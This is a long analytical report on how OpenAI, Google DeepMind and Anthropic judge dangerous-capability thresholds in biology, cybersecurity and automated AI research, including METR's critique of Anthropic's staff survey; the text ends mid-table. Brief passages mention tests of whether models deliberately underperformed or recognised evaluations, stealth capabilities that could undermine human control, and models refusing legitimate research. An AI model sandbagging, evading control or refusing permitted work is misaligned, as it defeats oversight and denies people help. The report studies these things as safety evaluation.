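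In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned about half of 153 novices to use AI as well as the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

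The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Claude Opus 4 was available from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Both had received precautionary classifications.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference, which fell just short of statistical significance, was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

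The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give ordinary novices a very large advantage, but it can't distinguish a modest advantage from none. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need at least 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

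Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as a worst case. The models often gave wrong details on one of the tasks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than people who had four hours of training. But the trial provided the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

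Computer-based studies show much bigger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. It suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

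The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". The planning result is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because writing a good plan is different from carrying it out. It suggests that the remaining barrier is practical skill, which is harder to measure than knowledge and may stop being a barrier if AI gets better at teaching it.

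This evidence doesn't show whether Astra meets the High threshold. The models in the large trial were about a year old when Astra came out, and Astra scores much higher on SecureBio's tests. A trial with Astra would help only if OpenAI first decided how much uplift counts as "meaningful". It's unclear whether making success 1.4 times as likely would qualify. Without a number, OpenAI could accept almost any result as consistent with its current label. Anthropic did choose numbers for its uplift trial, though one of them was unusable.

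### What the label tells the public

The label was informative in July 2025, when OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in biology. By September 2026, OpenAI had given the same label to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, all three GPT-5.6 models and Astra, including cheaper models as well as flagships, so the label no longer distinguishes these models from one another.

The wording makes it hard to know whether OpenAI has become more confident. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, which covers a model designed for life-science research, states that the test results "met our threshold for High capability". In the summary of the Astra system card, OpenAI writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches High in biology, but it later writes that it is treating the model as High as a precaution. Someone who read only the summary would think OpenAI had made a firm determination. The later statement is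 a better guide to what OpenAI believes, because it comes with detailed reasoning and an explicit warning that the conclusion could change.

Journalists and biosecurity specialists also had to interpret the label. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said in its first sentence that ChatGPT agent "might" raise the risk, but the headline left out "might". The biosecurity organisation NTI's *Risky Business* took the classification to mean that OpenAI believed the model could meaningfully help novices. That is a fair reading, though it leaves open how large OpenAI thought the risk was.

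Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI has little to gain from settling whether the biology label is warranted now that the safeguards exist. It did reach a conclusion about Astra in cybersecurity, where it could test hacking directly on computers.

Leaving the biology question open makes OpenAI's public models less useful for legitimate research. OpenAI deliberately trains them to withhold practical detail on such research as well as on dangerous requests, and Astra refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests. This caution is probably justified if the models are above the threshold. Otherwise, biologists without special access are losing useful help because of a danger that OpenAI has suspected for more than a year but not confirmed.

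## Google DeepMind's warning levels below its thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the safeguards for a capability threshold to a model without deciding whether the model had reached that threshold. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can report a weaker finding because its safety policy places an alert threshold below each of its main capability thresholds. Google doesn't yet treat a model as dangerous if it reaches only the alert threshold, but an improved version might cross the capability threshold before the next full round of tests. Four Gemini models released in 2025 and early 2026 reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, and Google concluded each time that the model had not reached the capability threshold.

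### From an alert to a decision

Google calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main routes Google has identified, if nobody added safeguards. A model reaches the cybersecurity CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm, though this definition, like most of its kind, contains no number.

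When it introduced the policy, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test its models often enough to "have notice before that threshold is reached". The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. This gap is a safety buffer, which the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for and terms a safety margin. OpenAI's indicative thresholds, by contrast, are scores suggesting that a model has already reached the capability threshold.

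Before releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google normally runs "early warning evaluations", giving the model the kinds of tools and computing budget a real attacker might use. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans involve stronger safeguards, but if Google finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it can change the alert threshold instead.

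Google may then decide that the model has reached the CCL or that it hasn't. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also describes a formal category for models that Google "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and Google applies safeguards to those models too. These terms are more informative than OpenAI's "treated as High" because they distinguish a model that is approaching the CCL from one that may have already reached it.

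An alert commits Google to very little. Under the framework, a model that has reached no critical capability level (CCL) is acceptable to release, with or without an alert. Google also doesn't promise in the framework to tell the public about alerts. The main disclosure clause concerns government authorities, and it applies only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Even then, Google only "aims" to share information. Google has reported alerts anyway, but the framework didn't require it to.

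In April 2026, Google added tracked capability levels, which cover abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Alerts, by contrast, concern how soon a model might reach a CCL. One tracked level covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Google had previously used the same definition for an experimental CCL. "Tracked level" is a less alarming label than "CCL", but Google has now attached formal rules for accepting the risk, which the experimental version lacked.

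### The alerts for Gemini 2.5

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A week later Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

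The card was six pages long. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) quote Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who called its information on safety tests "meager". Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that a fuller technical report would follow once the final version of the model was available to everyone. The introduction to the updated card of 9 May no longer included the promise of a separate report. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, about twelve weeks after the launch.

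The most important safety result was the cyber alert. The model crossed the alert threshold for helping attackers, but did not reach the critical capability level (CCL) for that or a separate CCL for carrying out attacks autonomously. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarised the tests, which included hacking challenges ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's main set.

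Google can reasonably call early results provisional because a preview is not the final version, but that is a poor reason to delay publishing them when people could already use the preview. Google may have had plenty of warning that its models were approaching the CCL, but outsiders had to wait months for the full account.

Before launching Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that considers several hypotheses before it answers, Google said it was taking "extra time" for safety evaluations, SecurityBrief Asia reported. Google launched the model on 1 August 2025, the date on its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Deep Think reached the alert thresholds for cybersecurity and for CBRN weapons, which include biological and chemical ones. For CBRN, Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself.

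In November 2025, Google reported that its "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met" by Deep Think. Anthropic appears never to have given such an answer for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI hasn't given one for ChatGPT agent. But Google announced the result in one sentence of a report on a different model, without describing the analysis. In the meantime, it had also revised its framework in September, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as sharpening the CCL definitions to identify the most critical threats. So it is unclear whether Google learned something new about Deep Think or judged it by a different standard.

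### Gemini 3 Pro

Google published a much fuller safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it launched the model:

| Area | Main result | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate answers, but generally too little detail or novelty | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 new ones | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | No significant increase over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
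| AI research | Total score far below the alert threshold | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (experimental) | 3 of 11 awareness tasks, 1 of 4 stealth tasks | None given | Not reached |

The cyber result shows why a company needs more than one test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, almost twice as many as its predecessors, which left the test close to saturation. It solved two of them through an unintended shortcut, but Google counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded even once.

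Google had expected the older challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 new ones. Each of the older challenges tests a single step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The new ones simulate a whole attack, in which the model has to scout a network, break in, explore further and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

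This is good evidence that the model couldn't reliably carry out such attacks alone, but a score of zero doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. A model that could solve one in ten challenges of this kind would still fail all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9^13 ≈ 0.25). A model might also complete most of an attack and fail at the last step. Google called these results preliminary and didn't report partial progress. The CCL concerns help for human attackers, who could do the last step themselves.

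Google described the cyber alert in two slightly different ways. It wrote in one passage that the alert threshold "continues to be met" after Gemini 2.5, and in another that the jump to 11 challenges takes the new model above it. Google may have raised the threshold when it revised the framework, but it gave no trigger score for either version, so readers can't check this.

Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, which Deep Think had reached, even though it did significantly better than earlier models on a set of biology benchmarks. It made a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning and did about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google explained that the new framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", since it is now based on an estimate of the harm a model would add instead of mainly on the model's ability.

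There is a good case for that change. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found it mostly saved time. Outside testers thought it could help technically trained users work faster but gave people with less training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results, apparently from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no large advantage from AI. But anyone following only the alerts would have concluded that Google's models had become less dangerous in biology, when the main change was in how Google measured the danger. Google still kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

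### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Google published the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* in February 2026. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, which quotes the card's cyber result, the model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold, but still didn't provide the uplift required for the CCL. Google said it would continue to deploy safeguards, much as it had in November.

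Google released its next flagship model in stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model on 30 September and said it was "rolling out soon". Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that the first users were vetted cyber defenders, who got access without the usual guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

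Google released the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, in an announcement by Kavukcuoglu. The same day, it updated the model card and published a post on its approach to safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Defenders therefore had about twelve days to look for flaws before everyone else got the model. That head start is a practical benefit of a staged release, though twelve days is a short time to repair software that hospitals depend on.

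Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It assesses the CBRN tracked level separately from the CCL and examines whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work with humans still involved.

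That finding matters because a model reaches Google's CCL for accelerating AI research only once it "has been used" to speed up progress substantially. Google could therefore confirm that a model had reached the CCL only after the acceleration had happened. An alert threshold is especially valuable here because it would provide the only formal advance warning.

Google's reporting has become much faster and more detailed since April 2025, but there may still be gaps. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, had no separate entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked first in late October. The framework requires a new full assessment only when a later version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier safety case. Google may have decided that the Argon assessment was enough for Carbon, but the list includes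 no explanation.

### How wide the buffer has to be

A buffer gives early notice only if models can't cross it between two rounds of tests. Suppose a company places a CCL at 80 points on some test and the alert threshold at 70. It tests every six months, and its models gain 3 points a month. In January the newest model scores 66, so there is no alert. In July the newest model scores 84, and the company learns at the same time that it has passed both the alert threshold and the CCL.

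The buffer was 10 points wide, but models gained 18 points between tests. It would have to be wider still if the company needed two months to prepare safeguards after an alert. Tests are also noisy. If a score can be 5 points too low, a model with a true ability of 74 might score 69 and set off no alert. To allow for all of this, the company needs:

buffer = monthly gain × (months between tests + months to prepare) + test error

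buffer = 3 × (6 + 2) + 5 = 29 points

The alert threshold should therefore be at 51, not 70. Monthly testing would allow a much narrower buffer of 14 points, but the original buffer would still be too narrow.

Real progress is less steady than this. Gemini models went from solving 6 of the hard cyber challenges to solving 11 in a single generation, a gain of 42 percentage points. A buffer of fewer than five challenges could have given no warning. Each challenge is also worth 8 points, so one lucky success can trigger an alert. UK AISI found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, and Google published its cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon almost eight months apart. Google released several smaller Flash models in between and can test unfinished versions, so the gap between tests was probably shorter.

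Google acknowledges the problem in its framework and says it may test more often or adjust alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. But it doesn't say how wide any buffer is or set a fixed interval between tests. The phrase "marginally earlier" is worrying because a marginal gap gives enough warning only if testing is very frequent.

A wide buffer has a drawback too, since it can make warnings less informative. In the invented example, an alert threshold of 51 would trigger an alert almost ten months before a model reached the CCL, and every model in those ten months would carry the same warning. Google's cyber alert similarly applied to every flagship from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first alert gave outsiders at least eight months' notice, counting from the June 2025 technical report, and Google used the time to build harder tests and add safeguards. Readers learned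 much less from the later alerts than from the scores.

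## Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

When Gemini 3 Pro nearly exhausted Google's hacking test, Google already had harder challenges to try. Anthropic was less prepared to test whether its models could automate AI research. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't do the work on its own. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

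The conclusion comes from the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries. It also worries that AI systems with dangerous goals could use the new technology against people. Its best guess is that automated research is the threat most likely to transform the world. But it rated the current risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best.

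### What the tests could no longer show

Anthropic listed five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software engineering problems | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.613, against a rule-out line of 0.60 |
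| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, but with low confidence |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No participant believed it met the threshold |

A score below 0.60 on the research projects would have shown that the model wasn't equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that equivalence. The software score of 47% is mildly reassuring, but solving set problems is only part of research, and Anthropic's report gave no cut-off for that score.

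Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It told them to assume better tools and scaffolding, which is the software around a model that helps it work through long tasks. The question had a sensible margin of safety, because a model that can't replace one junior researcher presumably can't replace the whole research staff.

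Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Staff said the model couldn't manage itself through a vague, week-long task and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These details let readers check whether later models still have the same weaknesses. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

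Anthropic believed Opus 4.6 was still far from being able to automate all its AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. It based its low risk rating on the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" full automation, which could also be true of a model that was fairly close.

### METR's objections

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and details of its follow-up conversations, neither of which it had included in the Risk Report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified a serious problem with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 40%. If all 16 people had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met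 the threshold, but a 40% chance is a poor basis for calling a risk "very low".

The survey's wording also favored answers that ruled the capability out. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told respondents that it was a main input to the decision on ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor issue, since explaining a survey's purpose is reasonable, but thought it could push some people towards reassuring answers.

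Five of the 16 people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and wrote in the model's system card that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report's account of the survey omitted the five initial answers. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It therefore classed the follow-up as a minor issue too, though it noted that employees might feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in conversation.

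The follow-up seems a bigger problem. If nearly a third of respondents misunderstood the question or changed their minds after thinking about it, some of the other 11 might have too. For example, one of them might have imagined a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Anthropic didn't find out, because it only followed up with people who gave worrying answers. Even if all its corrections were right, correcting mistakes in only one direction makes the overall result too reassuring.

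One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR called the published summary inaccurate and proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that, after follow-up, the other 15 put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary, so it published a second version of its review without this objection. It also expected Anthropic to restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the scaffolding improvements. The report omitted that word, which made the staff seem to have ruled out more than they had.

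Some of METR's objections would apply even to a perfectly worded survey. Its earlier trials of AI and programming had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it could do with better tools. These doubts don't mean that Opus 4.6 was more capable than the staff thought, since people can err in either direction.

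METR also pointed out that AI could make research progress dangerously fast without fully automating it, for example by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would become automated before research on weapons or hacking. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence.

### Why METR still agreed

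METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating from the evidence in the Risk Report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR didn't think this information was enough without the outside evidence.

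METR's reasoning is convincing for a review in May, but Anthropic couldn't have used evidence from months of public use when deciding whether to release the model. A company that relies on such evidence has to release a model to find out whether it is safe. The danger from Opus 4.6 was probably small, but the next model may be much more capable.

METR recommended that future surveys include an option such as "Very unlikely" (below 1%) or let people give any percentage. It also wanted more respondents, neutral wording and a better description of what access people had to the model and for how long. It suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on different inputs to AI research.

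METR reviewed the report under a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, also had a general right to block publication. It used neither right. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders might have noticed if no review had appeared. The right to block publication could still make a reviewer more cautious, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The published criticism was blunt enough to suggest that the veto hadn't softened it much.

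### What 16 answers can establish

Suppose that Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and that none of them thought the model met the threshold. The share of all staff who thought otherwise could still be fairly large. If that share is p, the chance that 16 random people include none of them is (1 − p)^16. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share compatible with the survey at 95% confidence:

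p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

So about 17% of the staff, or one in six, could have disagreed with the reported result. The limit depends heavily on how Anthropic counted the five people it followed up:

| Way of counting | Answers other than "unlikely" | Largest compatible share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |
| After follow-up, missing answer counted as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
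| After follow-up, missing answer left out | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Anthropic's summary | 0 of 16 | 17% |

The missing answer matters somewhat, but much less than the follow-up. The initial answers could not rule out that most of the staff thought Opus 4.6 had at least an even chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months. To lower the upper limit on the share of staff with that view to 5%, Anthropic would have needed 59 random respondents with no dissent.

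Anthropic chose the sample deliberately rather than at random, mixing people from general research channels with people in infrastructure and maintenance roles to make the group more representative. That was reasonable for such a small sample, but it means the calculation is only a rough guide.

These percentages also measure staff opinion, not the chance that the model could do the job. Surveying every employee would remove the sampling error, but the employees could still all be wrong. They use the same model, work for the same company and talk to each other, so 16 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 16 independent tests.

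### A new threshold and a stronger model

In April 2026, Anthropic described a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a system card. By then it had rewritten its threshold for automated research. In February, the threshold had been the ability to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to hugobowne's summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*, a model would meet the new, more specific threshold by substituting for all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

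Anthropic added the doubling criterion before METR published its review, but it partly addresses METR's complaint about acceleration without full automation. The criterion is also demanding, because Anthropic thinks extra effort has diminishing returns and that making each researcher about four times as productive would not double the pace of progress. If progress rose with the square root of effort, a fourfold increase would exactly double it, so Anthropic evidently expects returns to diminish faster than that. On this view, the median respondent, who reported that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, was describing a gain well short of the new threshold.

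hugobowne reports in *Section 2* that Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every automated research task in Anthropic's set. Anthropic surveyed staff again, this time 18 people, and concluded that the model didn't meet the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model's capabilities had risen faster than the previous trend. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers, another judgement that outsiders can't easily check.

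Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2 in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic used the model heavily for coding, data generation and tasks it performs with some independence, but had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many such exploratory versions. A system card normally accompanies a release, so outsiders might otherwise never have heard of Model 2. That would have been a serious omission, because the danger of automated research comes mainly from how a company uses a model internally.

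In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes CoBench, a harder test that Anthropic used in August. The model has to find the underlying causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had previously solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5, a later model, 50.3%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

This improved on the saturated tests because the scores left room for progress. But the 85% line is itself an expert judgement. Anthropic had also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, which lowered that model's score and probably made Model 2's lead over it look larger. On Anthropic's general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress by Mowshowitz's estimate. He suspected that Anthropic had built Model 2 for internal work. If so, the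 general index would understate the abilities that matter most for this risk.

Anthropic concluded in August that AI was accelerating its research but hadn't doubled the pace. Axios quoted the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". According to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of Anthropic engineers now thought AI could replace junior employees within several months.

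So Anthropic could no longer argue that its models couldn't replace even a junior researcher and were therefore safely below the threshold. It now had to argue that replacing junior staff was still far from replacing everyone or doubling the pace of progress. That may well be true, but Anthropic no longer had its earlier margin of safety.

### The November determination

METR had much greater access to Anthropic's private data when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it thought it was "plausible" that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic regarded as an early warning of much faster acceleration.

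Outsiders can't properly judge that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. These disclosures are much better than silence, because readers know that the published reasoning is incomplete and that more data wouldn't necessarily settle the question.

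Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the announcement from an amendment to the company's prospectus, the document it files for potential investors. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

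Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. Basing a determination on a forecast makes sense when tests are saturated and proof would come too late. But it makes expert judgement even more important than it was in February, because no test of an existing model could show that the forecast was wrong.

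### How to report expert judgement

A company that relies on its experts should report how many people it asked, how it chose them and how many replied. In February, Anthropic disclosed the number of participants and their mix of roles, but not the response rate. If 60 people had received the survey and only 16 had replied, the other 44 might have held different views. Employees also have reasons to want a model released, so some respondents should come from outside the company.

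Anthropic acknowledged that some of the use behind the experts' February answers involved earlier versions of Opus 4.6. To weigh those answers, a reader also needs to know how long each expert had used the model, what tools they had and whether they had tried to give it a whole project, because someone who has only used it to fix small errors has little basis for judging whether it could replace a colleague.

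Anthropic should publish the exact question and answer options, since it had no obvious security reason to withhold them. Respondents should give their own probabilities, and the company should publish the range as well as the median, because dissent can be more important than the average in this kind of survey. If 14 people put the chance at 1% and two put it at 60%, the median is 1%, but the two may have found a way of using the model that nobody else tried. The company should publish their reasons next to the majority's.

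A company can still ask respondents to clarify their answers, but it should publish both the initial and the revised results. It should follow up with all respondents or a random sample of them, preferably through someone outside the company. OpenAI gave even less detail than Anthropic when it cited unspecified "expert assessments" in its August 2026 warning about Astra.

A good summary might report, to use invented numbers, that 48 of 60 randomly chosen researchers replied, all of whom had used the final model for at least two weeks. In this example, their median estimate was 4%, half of the answers were between 1% and 12%, and three people said 50% or more. After an outsider discussed the question with each respondent, one of the three lowered their estimate and someone else raised theirs to 55%. This would take only a few more lines than Anthropic's summary in February, and readers could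 see that three people still disagreed.

Companies could also check how well their experts forecast. In February, Anthropic asked staff what Opus 4.6 could become within three months, so by the end of May it could have compared their answers with what had happened. One survey would reveal little about anyone's judgement, but a published record covering several models would help readers decide how much weight to give the next survey.

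## Anthropic's close call on Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

Anthropic also relied heavily on expert opinion to judge whether its models could help someone create new biological or chemical weapons. On 9 June 2026 it released its most capable model so far as Claude Mythos 5, available only to a small group of vetted partners, and as Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for the public. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had applied the safeguards for a threshold without deciding whether the model had reached it. This time it decided that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added safeguards anyway.

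### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. This is roughly the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out for Opus 4, except that the Opus 4 threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

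The CB-2 threshold covers novel weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to develop and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic changed this definition in May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5.

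Anthropic still isn't sure whether its models have CB-1 capabilities. It treats Mythos 5 as having them, as it did several earlier models, and would need "compelling evidence to the contrary" to stop. It did make a determination about CB-2.

### What version 3 changed

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the safeguards of a particular AI Safety Level, so it presented its tests as ruling a threshold in or out. Version 3 still requires the company to say which thresholds its models have crossed, but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic publishes this assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what the models can do, how people might misuse them and how well the safeguards work.

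Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. It couldn't specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model had reached future thresholds, and it had found fixed lists of future safeguards "overly rigid". It also argued that if a careful company paused alone, that could let the least careful companies set the pace. So it separated what it would do from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it couldn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

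An overall assessment is useful in a case like Mythos 5 because it lets a company say that a model is below a threshold but still worrying. But it also makes the conclusion depend more on the safeguards. If Anthropic thinks its safeguards keep the risk low, it may publish less detail on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Those safeguards had a large gap between May 2025 and April 2026, when the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 contractors had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

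### The evidence in April and June

Anthropic first applied the new approach in April to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it gave only to selected partners. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling good ideas from bad ones. The evidence for Mythos 5 in June was more worrying:

| Evidence | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) |
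|---|---|---|
| Experts probing the model | More than a dozen; median rating of 2 out of 4, and nobody gave a 4 | Number and median not published; chemistry ratings at or near specialist level |
| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | 10 biologists; no plan both owed much to the model and seemed likely to work | 5 teams of three; every plan had critical gaps |
| Designing biological sequences, compared with 57 skilled people | Average in the top quarter, below the best person | Similar average, but one of eight attempts beat the best person's design |
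| Generalists against specialists, both with AI | No such test | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

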